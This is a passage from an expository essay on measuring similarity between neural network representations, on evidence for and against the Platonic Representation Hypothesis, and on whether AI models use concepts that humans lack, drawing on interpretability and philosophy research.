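where $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. One can turn it into a similarity score, $1-d/\lVert Y\rVert_F$, which is 1 for a perfect match. Unlike CCA, it counts any stretching as a difference.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which The Transmitter calls the de facto standard in machine learning, is

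$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by rotation, reflection and overall scaling, though stretching individual directions can change it. Because it squares covariances, the directions with the largest variance dominate the score, so two networks can have a high CKA even if they differ in all the lower-variance directions.

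Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) starts from the $k$ inputs closest to each input $i$, which form the set $N_X(i)$ in the first network and $N_Y(i)$ in the second. The score is the average fraction that the two sets share:

$$\text{mKNN}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

The overlap depends only on which inputs are nearest to which. Suppose that photographs of cats, dogs and lorries form three well-separated clusters in one network, each with more than $k$ photographs, and that the cats are closer to the dogs than to the lorries. If a second network had the same clusters but with the positions of the dogs and lorries swapped, the overlap would still be 1.

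### Scoring models A and B

Model A represents the four objects by colour and shape, and model B represents them by colour and $m$. The table gives their score on each measure and the average score after random re-pairing. To re-pair, we keep A's vectors fixed and assign B's four vectors to the objects in random order.

| Measure | Score for A and B | Average after re-pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | −0.5 | 0 |
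| Average canonical correlation | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0 | 1/3 |
| Linear CKA | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Mutual 2-nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.5 | 2/3 |

A CKA of 0.5 is the lowest score that any re-pairing gives, so it doesn't indicate moderate similarity here. Of the 24 ways to assign B's vectors to the objects, eight reproduce A's arrangement and score 1, and the other 16 score 0.5. The average is 2/3, so A and B are less alike than random assignment would make them on average. The neighbour overlap can't be below 0.5 either, because each object has only three possible neighbours, so any two sets of two share at least one. With so few objects, even a perfect CKA would be poor evidence of similarity, since random assignment produces one a third of the time.

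Distance correlation and CKA give A and B very different scores, although The Transmitter describes representational similarity analysis (RSA) and CKA as formally equivalent once RSA includes a step that subtracts averages. Subtracting averages can evidently change the scores a lot.

CKA also changes if we stretch the colour direction. If both models tripled the number for colour, their CKA would rise from 0.5 to 81/82, or about 0.99, though A would still have no part for $m$ and B none for shape. Their average canonical correlation would stay at 0.5.

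### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

In their best-known evidence for convergence, Huh and colleagues compare vision models with language models. They give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions, then check whether pictures that are neighbours in the first model have captions that are neighbours in the second. They found that this overlap increases as the models become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

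The hypothesis is that models become more similar as they improve, so a high similarity score for one pair of models would not establish it. Similarity can also rise and then level off well short of a perfect match.

### How size inflates similarity scores

More capable models are usually larger, and Gröger and colleagues show that size alone can raise a similarity score.

They call the first problem the width confounder. Suppose that the activation vectors of two networks are unrelated random numbers, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other is zero on average, but in a sample of $n$ inputs it will be a little above or below zero by chance. Its average square is $1/(n-1)$. CKA's numerator adds up these squares for all $d_xd_y$ pairs of neurons, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. If $C$ is the table of covariances,

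$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_xd_y}{n-1}.$$

With 1,000 neurons in each network and 1,001 inputs, the expected total is 1,000. A perfectly matched pair of neurons would add only about 1.

CKA divides this total by a similar quantity for each network, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average CKA after random re-pairing as $\sqrt{p_Xp_Y}/(n-1)$, where $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are participation ratios, which measure how many directions each network's vectors effectively vary along. For A and B both ratios are 2, hence the 2/3 in the table. For unrelated random vectors with $d$ dimensions, the average is roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 when there are as many inputs as dimensions and 0.89 when there are eight times as many dimensions as inputs. Trained networks usually have lower baselines than this because their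 vectors vary mostly along fewer directions.

Wide networks look alike because random vectors with very many dimensions have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to one another. In each network, every input is therefore about equally far from every other. Gröger and colleagues prove that this also inflates the score when two networks do share something. In their example, CKA approaches 1 as the networks get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed, however small the real similarity is.

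*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity score of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture and that learning makes models less alike. That may be right, but trained and untrained networks can have different chance baselines, so the two scores are comparable only after correcting for chance.

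Neighbour overlap has a much smaller baseline. Two random sets of $k$ neighbours, drawn from $n-1$ inputs, share on average a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of their members, regardless of network width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 1%.

The depth confounder affects every measure. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. The highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, and the number of comparisons rises quickly with depth, from four for two 2-layer networks to 16,384 for two 128-layer networks. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected excess is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The effect therefore grows slowly, but it appeared when they simulated unrelated random layers.

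### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They keep the first model's vectors in place and randomly reassign the second model's vectors to the inputs, using the same shuffle for every layer. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After several hundred shuffles, they take a threshold $t$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed, and rescale the original score $s$:

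$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-t}{1-t},\,0\right)$$

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. A perfect score remains 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. Shuffling before choosing the best layers is important because the scores of unrelated models still rose with depth when each pair of layers was corrected separately before taking the maximum.

They applied this to Huh and colleagues' comparison, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, 12 language models and 17 vision models, for 204 pairs of models in all. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language model's capability and the similarity score. The table gives some of the results. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.

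| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the trend disappeared in the global measures, which use the distances or inner products between all inputs, but nearly all of it remained in neighbour overlap. The same pattern appeared in comparisons between language models and video models.

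The models' representations were similar in which inputs were near one another, but not in how near they were. Gröger and colleagues compared the distances using a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs that are very close together. Its raw scores were close to 1, but after calibration they fell to about zero, and for most pairs of models they were indistinguishable from chance.

Based on this evidence, the researchers proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. The name refers to Aristotle's discussion of relations in his *Categories*.

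All 204 pairs of vision and language models scored significantly above chance on the measures of global similarity as well as the local ones. The increase in global similarity with capability largely disappeared, though correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 remained. The correlation of 0.84 for neighbour overlap means that more capable models tend to share more of their neighbours, not that the models share 84% of them.

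### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and also depends on numerical values. Their different results might therefore have nothing to do with local versus global structure.

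To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. One can build it by linking the closest pair of inputs, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that is already connected, directly or through other inputs. For $n$ inputs, the tree has $n-1$ links. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share, regardless of length.

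On the same kind of data, with the same calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than chance would produce, and the overlap generally increased with model size. You et al. conclude that relations between inputs converge globally as well as locally.

They then required the models to agree on distances too. Each shared neighbour or link counted in full only if its distance was the same in both models, after a rescaling. Otherwise its weight was

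$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two distances and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. At $\tau=1$, the models kept 86% of their neighbour score and 83% of their tree score. At $\tau=0.1$, where a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.39, they kept 39% and 35%. At $\tau=0.01$ they kept less than 6% of either.

A stricter rule inevitably lowers scores, so its effect on the trend is more informative. Within families of language models, the rank correlation between size and score averaged 0.91 for neighbours and 0.77 for trees when distances were ignored. At $\tau=0.1$, it averaged 0.38 and 0.39. Reducing all the scores by the same factor would not have changed the correlation, which depends only on their order. The drop is therefore good evidence that agreement about distances grows less reliably with size than agreement about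 neighbours.

The evidence for global structure is weaker because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly measures the overlap of single nearest neighbours. This would explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between tree overlap and neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs. The trees shared more of the other links than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend with size.

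Shi and colleagues also question whether global convergence disappears after calibration. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.6 with a chance baseline of 0.1, and another scores 0.55 with a baseline of 0.5. The best score is 0.6, but the threshold is based on the highest chance score in each shuffle, so it will be about 0.5. The calibrated score is then 0.2, whereas calibrating the best pair by itself would have given about 0.56. In a family of models where the highest baseline grows faster than the best score, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. On the first LLaMA family of language models, it changed a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead used a fixed layer, either in the middle of the model or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that the question of global convergence remains open.

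That conclusion seems fair, though their explanation doesn't obviously cover all the results. In the earlier study, the trend for bias-corrected CKA also disappeared, falling from 0.65 to −0.01. By Shi and colleagues' calculation, that version has an average baseline of zero at every layer, so the highest baseline can't be growing with size.

Researchers also disagree about how the number of inputs affects the result. According to Shi and colleagues, the 2026 study *Back into Plato's Cave* found that neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapses on much larger collections of pictures unless $k$ grows in proportion, and inferred that the models share only coarse structure. But ten neighbours are about the nearest 1% of 1,024 pictures and the nearest 0.001% of a million. Two models might agree about which pictures show cats and still disagree about which ten cat pictures most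 resemble a given one. A shared concept of a cat might require only the first kind of agreement. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to $k$ covering a smaller share of the inputs. In some of their own tests, the overlap stayed nearly stable when $k$ was a fixed proportion of the inputs.

Two models could agree on neighbours but not on distances just because they were trained with different objectives. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simplified model of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to place related inputs close together. Two networks with different contrastive objectives learn the same relation between inputs, but for one choice of settings a squared distance $D$ in the first network becomes $2(1-e^{-D})$ in the second. Squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become about 0.79 and 1.73, so a fourfold difference shrinks to a little over twofold. The order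 of the distances is unchanged, so the networks agree on every neighbour and on the whole spanning tree, but their CKA is below 1. The proof covers an idealised case, and some of the researchers' predictions failed on trained networks that didn't meet its assumptions. But it shows that a low CKA doesn't necessarily mean that two networks divide up the inputs differently.

### Matching features one at a time

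All of these scores describe whole layers, so researchers have to compare individual features to find out whether two models share a particular concept. The simplest way is to train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model, give both models the same text, and pair the features whose activations are most strongly correlated. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) report in *SharedSAE* that this pairs only a minority of features. But an unpaired feature isn't necessarily specific to its model, because two SAEs can learn different features even from the same model.

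Crosscoders avoid matching by learning one dictionary for several models at once (described in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). The crosscoder encodes the activation vectors that all the models produce for the same text as one list of active features. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct that model's vector. If a feature's direction is long in one model and close to zero in another, researchers count the feature as specific to the first.

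The number of features a crosscoder identifies as shared depends on how researchers train it. One common method of keeping the number of active features small can make shared features look specific to one model, according to *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes the opposite error. It compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only some of its parts. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model, but the paper reports that the standard training method overestimates sharing when two models' activations differ substantially. Some of the supposedly shared features had opposite directions in the two models.

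Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, all from different developers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to be the same feature in all four. During training, the method usually selects the active features for all the models using either the four jointly or one picked at random. Each decoder is trained to reconstruct its own model's vectors from that model's codes and from the other models' codes.

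This shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did, and its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as features matched after training. Selecting the active features jointly for all the models guarantees some agreement, so Ognev and colleagues also tested selecting them separately for each model. All four models still used most features to a similar degree.

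*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) takes a similar approach, using one SAE for several language models. For each of 590 selected features, the researchers listed the inputs that activated it most strongly in each model and compared the lists between models. They measured overlap as the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The median was 0.569, which means that two lists of equal length share about 73% of their entries. The 590 features were not a random sample, so the figure shows that some features match well but not how many do.

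A successful shared dictionary is weaker evidence for shared concepts than it appears from these numbers. Training rewards agreement, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge, and the encoders keep what they learned even when features are later selected for each model separately. More fundamentally, models with different parts can have a perfect shared dictionary. For A and B, it needs only four features, one for each object. The feature for the blue square points to (1, 1) in A and to (1, 0) in B. Only one feature is active at a time, both models are reconstructed exactly, and every feature has a correlation of 1 between them. The dictionary shows that both models distinguish the same four objects, but it doesn't show that A represents them by colour and shape while B represents them by colour and $m$.

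Correlating the four object features across the two models could not reveal the difference, but an intervention could, because changing the first number turns a red circle into a blue circle in A and into a blue square in B.

### What convergence would mean for a model's own concepts

If the Platonic hypothesis were true in its strongest form, every distance between representations would be the same in all sufficiently capable models. Individuating concepts separately for each model would then be harmless but largely unnecessary, because a concept's position in one model would have a counterpart in every other.

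The evidence so far supports a more limited agreement between models, mainly about which inputs are close together. Such agreement isn't enough for Churchland's rule, which identifies a concept by its position among all the others, because two models can have the same neighbourhoods but arrange them differently. It fits better with Shea's proposal that clusters carry content however they are arranged. But high neighbour overlap doesn't by itself show that two models have the same clusters, and Shea's account also requires the clusters to play the right role in how each model performs its task.

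Shared training data may explain much of the agreement between models. Language models learn from much of the same text, and many vision models learn from similar collections of photographs. *Convergence Without Understanding* attributes the similarity that remains after training to common architecture and common statistics in the data, and finds that the models it compares are more alike in how they represent inputs than in how they reason about them. If shared data is the cause, models trained on very different data might not converge. To test this, researchers would have to vary the data and the architecture separately, which they can't do by comparing existing models.

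The choice of test inputs also limits what the results show, as it did with the two tank networks. When the inputs are pictures with captions, a person wrote each caption and mentioned what seemed worth mentioning. A vision model might group pictures by a texture property that people never describe. The language model could not learn about that property from the captions, so the grouping could only lower the score. Such tests are therefore best at detecting agreement on distinctions that people already make.

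Agreement between models also doesn't show what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that without a criterion for what determines a representation's content, supporters of the Platonic hypothesis may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation of reality.

Models can also converge with each other without converging with people. Two networks that both used B's code would score perfectly on every measure in this section, and their features would match one for one. But both would have a separate part for $m$, which English has no word for, and none for shape. Many models can share a distinction that humans lack, and finding it in a second model would be evidence that it wasn't an accident of the first model's training.

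## Do models use distinctions for which humans have no concept?

English has no word for $m$, the property that groups a red square with a blue circle, but we can explain it in half a sentence. The lack of a word is therefore weak evidence that a concept is foreign to us. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*, and English speakers easily understand the difference.

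The claim that a network has a concept humans lack may mean three things. The feature might have no name but be easy to describe, as $m$ is. People might not have the concept now but be able to learn it with effort, perhaps from examples rather than a definition. Or the concept might be beyond human grasp. A clear description is enough to show that a feature lacks only a name, and successful teaching shows that people can learn the concept. Showing that a concept is beyond human grasp is much harder, because a new attempt to explain it might succeed after others have failed.

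Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, a model-specific concept becomes human once someone learns to use and discuss it.

### What a search with human labels can find

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) call a distinction a "xeno-representation" if a model represents and uses it but humans have no adequate concept for it. They ask why interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts, such as refusal and sentiment, when networks could organise information in an enormous number of ways. Their answer is that most methods can find little else. Probes need human labels. Sparse autoencoders don't, but researchers commonly judge the resulting features by whether they can give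 them coherent names.

Freiesleben makes the same point about testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which cannot test for a concept that no human has because nobody could label the training images. Researchers train a linear probe for a concept, such as the colour red, and take the direction at right angles to the probe's boundary as the concept's vector. They then add or subtract this vector and see whether the network's predictions change. They found, for example, that one network relies on red to recognise fire engines.

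A unit can also be labelled with a human concept that it matches only loosely. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues labelled units of image classifiers by comparing the region where a unit was most active with the region where people saw a given object. Their score was the area the two regions shared, divided by the area that either covered. Freiesleben objects that they accepted a label at a score of only 4%, and that even their best example units reached no more than 30%. A unit labelled "aeroplane" might therefore detect something else, or be one part of a pattern spread over many units, and a low score is consistent with either.

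Failing to find a human concept in a model doesn't show that the model uses a non-human one. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes for six concepts that chess players use, including control of the centre and knight outposts. In the early layers, their best probes were about 80 to 85% accurate for well-defined concepts. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65%, which they describe as a drift toward "alien representations".

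Every probe was for a human concept, so the result shows only that these concepts are harder to read from the later layers. Whatever replaced them might be ordinary, such as information about the model's next move. The accuracies also depend on the probes. The most flexible of the three kinds used the activations for the whole input, but it reached only 67% for pawn play in the centre, against 86% for the best kind. Having more information can't make a concept less available, so the flexible probe had probably not learned well from its training examples.

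Lomasov and colleagues see a parallel in work by Shani and colleagues, who found that people and language models compress information differently. Compressing information means keeping less detail, for instance by treating many different birds simply as birds. Two systems could keep different amounts of detail about birds and still agree on which animals are birds, so a difference in compression doesn't by itself show that a language model has a category that people lack.

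Researchers may need human concepts to interpret a network even when their method doesn't start from those concepts. Boge (2024) discusses an example in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's future positions from its past ones, with all the information about the past passing through three units. One unit's activation matched the pendulum's damping constant, another's matched its spring constant, and the third was barely active. The researchers hadn't given the network either constant, but Boge points out that they could recognise the constants only because they already knew which quantities to plot the activations against. If a unit had tracked a quantity that physics doesn't use, the same plots might have looked like noise.

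### Features that predict well but mean little to us

Freiesleben thinks that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. His main evidence for the non-human ones is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In a famous case, noise too faint for people to notice made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that such failures occur because networks rely on features that people don't use but that predict the right label, even for new images. One such feature could be a texture typical of sweaters, which people may ignore because a sweater's shape is easier to see from a distance.

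This evidence shows that something other than the features people use affects the output, but it doesn't identify a particular non-human concept. By Freiesleben's own criteria, a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. We can't tell from an adversarial image which part of the network to examine, or how foreign the features are to people. The sweater texture only needs describing, but perhaps nobody can say what the faint noise has in common with a gibbon. Freiesleben leaves open whether humans could understand such features in principle.

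Boge rejects the suggestion that adversarial examples reveal alien concepts. He thinks networks have "functional concept proxies" instead. A proxy does everything a concept would do in one set of tasks, but not in some other task. His main example is a network that generates pictures of rooms and landscapes. When Bau and colleagues switched off the units they had matched with trees, fewer trees appeared in the pictures, so in this task the units functioned as a concept of trees would. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges in the network's pictures of bedrooms. Someone with a concept of beds would be unlikely to connect beds with smudges, so Boge concludes that the network had learned only which pixel patterns occur together.

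Boge argues against alien concepts with a comparison. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man who had put on a little make-up, we would wonder whether the officer was ill rather than say he had alien concepts. But the comparison works only if the disguise is slight. The noise on the panda is slight to a human eye, though it might be a complete disguise to a network that identifies animals by fine texture. Boge himself quotes Ilyas and colleagues' remark that these features are fragile "under a human-selected notion of similarity". Model B would look faulty to us in the same way, since changing its number for colour turns a red circle into a blue square. The smudges are better evidence for Boge's view, because they are mistakes by the standard of the network's own task, which was to make pictures that could pass for photographs.

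Boge expects networks to find useful features that people don't understand. Researchers call a network a "Clever Hans" if it succeeds by relying on accidental features of its data, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his trainer. In Boge's "Actually Smart Hans Problem", a network succeeds by relying on sound features for which no scientist has a concept. He says this could easily happen, but his detailed examples all concern quantities that physicists already know.

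One of these examples suggests how to look for an unknown quantity. Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer carried any information. In one simulation, the network then did no better than chance. In another, the network still beat chance until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which electrons and positrons scatter. If a network still beat chance after researchers had removed every quantity they could think of, it would be using one they had not thought of, though that quantity might be simple.

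### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a network's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and strong players lacked. Following Been Kim, a co-author, they represent human knowledge as a set H and machine knowledge as an overlapping set M. The concepts they looked for are in M − H, the part of M outside H.

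They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It must be useful for some task and contain nothing irrelevant. To find one, a computer searched AlphaZero's activation space for the simplest vector that met a set of conditions specific to the concept:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that the concept's conditions hold.}$$

Here $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and keeping it small tends to make most entries zero. Because the researchers were interested in concepts that lead to a plan, they used both the network's activations and the sequences of moves that AlphaZero generates when it searches ahead.

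They then used two filters to discard most unsuitable candidates. A concept had to be teachable, so they checked whether it helped another AI system that did not already have it. It also had to be new, so they compared the activation vectors produced by AlphaZero's own games with those produced by human games, and kept only concepts containing information found in the first set but not the second.

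The pupils were four top grandmasters, all of whom had won a world title. They tried to find the right moves in positions chosen to illustrate a concept, and then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions. Afterwards, all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often. In one position, most players would capture with a rook to continue their attack on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

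That is good evidence that people can learn something from AlphaZero's examples, but weaker evidence about what they learned. The study compares four players with their own earlier performance, measured by how often they agree with AlphaZero's moves. A player might also improve just by noticing that the answer was often a quiet, surprising move. The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human grasp, because its filters kept only concepts that another system could learn, and its players were among the people most likely to learn them.

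It is also unclear whether the concepts were new in the sense that *quark* was once new. Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combine familiar chess concepts in ways that depart from traditional principles, and they count new connections between existing concepts as part of M − H. They suspect that human players have fixed ideas about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero does not. If so, the grandmasters mainly learned when to use ideas they already had. Whether that amounts to learning a new concept depends on how we individuate concepts. If a concept's inferential role determines its identity, a new connection can create a new concept, but Fodor would say that the players had only learned new facts.

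AlphaZero's strength also doesn't show whether it uses concepts that humans lack. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: greater computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that humans don't have. Only the last would require a new concept.

### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without any new vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that most communication between people and models will need new words, which would name human concepts for the model or the model's concepts for us. They assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and argue for what to do if that is true.

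A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues added new words to models and trained only the embeddings of those words, using preference data, which consist of pairs of responses with one marked as better by some standard. They taught models $\text{length}_H$ and $\text{diverse}_H$, which stand for human ideas about how long and how varied responses should be, and used these words in prompts to control responses. A third word, $\text{good}_M$, stands for the model's own standard of a good response. They could learn what that standard was by asking for responses that are $\text{good}_M$.

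The subscripts distinguish a model's concepts from those of humans and other models. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activity roughly matched the sentiment of a text, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet discovered. This is sensible, but a new label doesn't show that there is a difference. $\text{Good}_M$ might turn out to mean "long, polite and full of lists", which we can already express in ordinary words.

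Hewitt and colleagues concede that any concept may have a description in existing language, though perhaps a long one. They therefore argue for new words mainly because they are convenient. We could get by without the word "house", but we would have to explain what we meant every time. This argument supports the claim that some of a model's concepts lack a name, but not the claim that people couldn't understand them.

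They also expect the gap to widen as models improve, rather than close by itself, since a system that outperforms people presumably does something that people don't know how to do. That is plausible for skills, but on Schut and colleagues' account, a system could outperform people simply by calculating more.

### How much of a model's activity can it put into words?

Researchers might also identify a language model's concepts through the words it produces. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues published a method called the Jacobian lens. As Pierucci and colleagues describe it, the lens finds patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so it can show which small internal changes would make a given word more likely.

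Gurnee and colleagues call the set of representations found this way "J-space". They compare it to the global workspace proposed in some theories of consciousness, a limited workspace whose contents become available to many mental processes, including speech. J-space makes up only part of the model's internal activity, so some of what the model does happens outside the representations that are well placed to affect what it says.

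That isn't evidence that the rest of the activity is alien. Scientists can describe how people's eyes detect edges and how people keep their balance, even though people can't report either process themselves. A feature outside J-space might be just as easy to describe once researchers found it. Being in J-space also doesn't guarantee that we share the concept. For example, a pattern that makes the word "good" more likely might represent $\text{good}_M$.

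Another method, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation vector into a description in words and then tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. The quality of the reconstruction shows how much information the description preserved. Information might be lost because humans lack a concept for it, or because the description was too short or badly written. Both methods measure how well a system expresses its internal states, whereas Pierucci and colleagues are interested in a case where even a perfect report would contain no human concept matching the state.

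### Does counting show that some concepts are beyond us?

Pierucci and colleagues define M as the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the subset that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them, and the xeno-representations are whatever remains:

$$X = M \setminus H$$

Here, H contains only representations in the model, so it lies entirely inside M. This differs from the AlphaZero study, where H contained everything humans know, including knowledge the machine lacks.

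The claim depends heavily on what "adequately" and "available" mean, and Pierucci and colleagues use these words inconsistently. They introduce their claim as stronger than saying that models have concepts people could come to understand, but at the end they hope for "eventual semantic understanding" of xeno-representations where possible. One of their invented examples, the "echoid", makes distant parts of a text more likely to share a spelling feature. They say that people could describe it completely, which would put it in H.

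One argument that there could be distinctions for which humans have no concept is that possible distinctions can outnumber possible descriptions. Let $\mathcal Z$ be the set of all states that a layer could be in. Any subset of $\mathcal Z$ defines a distinction between the states inside it and those outside. A description is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings can be put in a numbered list. If $\mathcal Z$ is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that no numbered list can contain all its subsets, so most distinctions have no finite description.

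The proof is correct, but it also applies to whole numbers. Most sets of whole numbers have no finite description, and this doesn't make arithmetic alien. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't settle the important question of which distinctions a network actually computes. They also note that real networks store numbers with limited precision, so $\mathcal Z$ is finite and every subset has a finite description, if only a list of its members. The gap is then about how long the descriptions are.

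For example, ten neurons that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states, and the set of those states has $2^{1024}$ subsets. There are fewer than $2^{1001}$ descriptions of up to 1,000 binary digits, so fewer than one subset in eight million has a description that short.

Suppose another neuron takes these ten as input. It has ten weights and a threshold, each stored in eight bits, for a total of 88 bits. It can therefore pick out at most $2^{88}$ of the subsets, and its weights and threshold describe whichever one it picks out. Similarly, a whole network's design and weights are a finite description of every distinction it computes, so it could never use most of the subsets that have no description shorter than a list of their members.

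A list of a large language model's weights lets us work out which inputs a feature responds to, but it runs to billions of numbers and is not an explanation. People may lack a short description of the feature that they can understand, but they don't need one to have a concept. Small children learn to recognise dogs from examples, although nobody can write a brief definition that picks out every dog in every photograph. The grandmasters learned from examples too. People may therefore be able to learn a model's feature even if it has no short description.

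The argument therefore leaves open whether xeno-representations exist, and Pierucci and colleagues say that only experiments can settle it. One of their hypothetical candidates would respond to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that resolves unexpectedly and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. They suggest that the model could be using a category more precise than our "violated expectation", for which we have no concept. They also imagine steering a model halfway from *love* to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. As they acknowledge, a halfway point exists between any two vectors, so the question is whether a model does anything systematic there.

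### Could we recognise a concept that we can't translate?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt that the strongest claim makes sense. He took having a conceptual scheme, a way of dividing up the world, to go with having a language. He therefore asked what could persuade us that other beings had a language if we could translate none of it.

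One answer is that its sentences are mostly true. But Davidson thought that we understand truth in a language by stating, in our own language, the conditions under which each of its sentences is true. If so, we don't really grasp the idea of sentences that are true but untranslatable. Another answer is that the language organises the world differently. Davidson replied that organising requires several things to organise, such as the clothes in a wardrobe. If we can say what the other beings are organising, we already share many concepts with them.

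Davidson also considered cases where translation fails only in part. To interpret people, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things. When a difference remains, we can say that they have either a different concept or the same concept but different beliefs. He saw no clear line between the two.

One reply draws on the distinction Pierucci and colleagues make between designating a representation and interpreting it. Designating it means specifying which internal structure one is talking about, for example by its coordinates or by a procedure for finding it. Interpreting it means saying what it represents. Researchers can designate a structure, alter it and measure the effects before anyone can interpret it. Similarly, researchers have found that sperm whales combine elements such as rhythm and tempo in their calls, although much of what the calls do remains unknown.

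This shows that translation doesn't have to come first. But being able to locate and move something doesn't show that it represents anything, since one can do both to a gear in a clock. By Pierucci and colleagues' definition, a representation must track some regularity across contexts. To show that a structure does this, researchers would have to predict which new inputs will activate it, and the better they could do that, the closer they would be to understanding the concept. Evidence that a structure is a representation is therefore also a start on translating it. Davidson's argument still has force against the idea of a representation that we could never understand, even in part.

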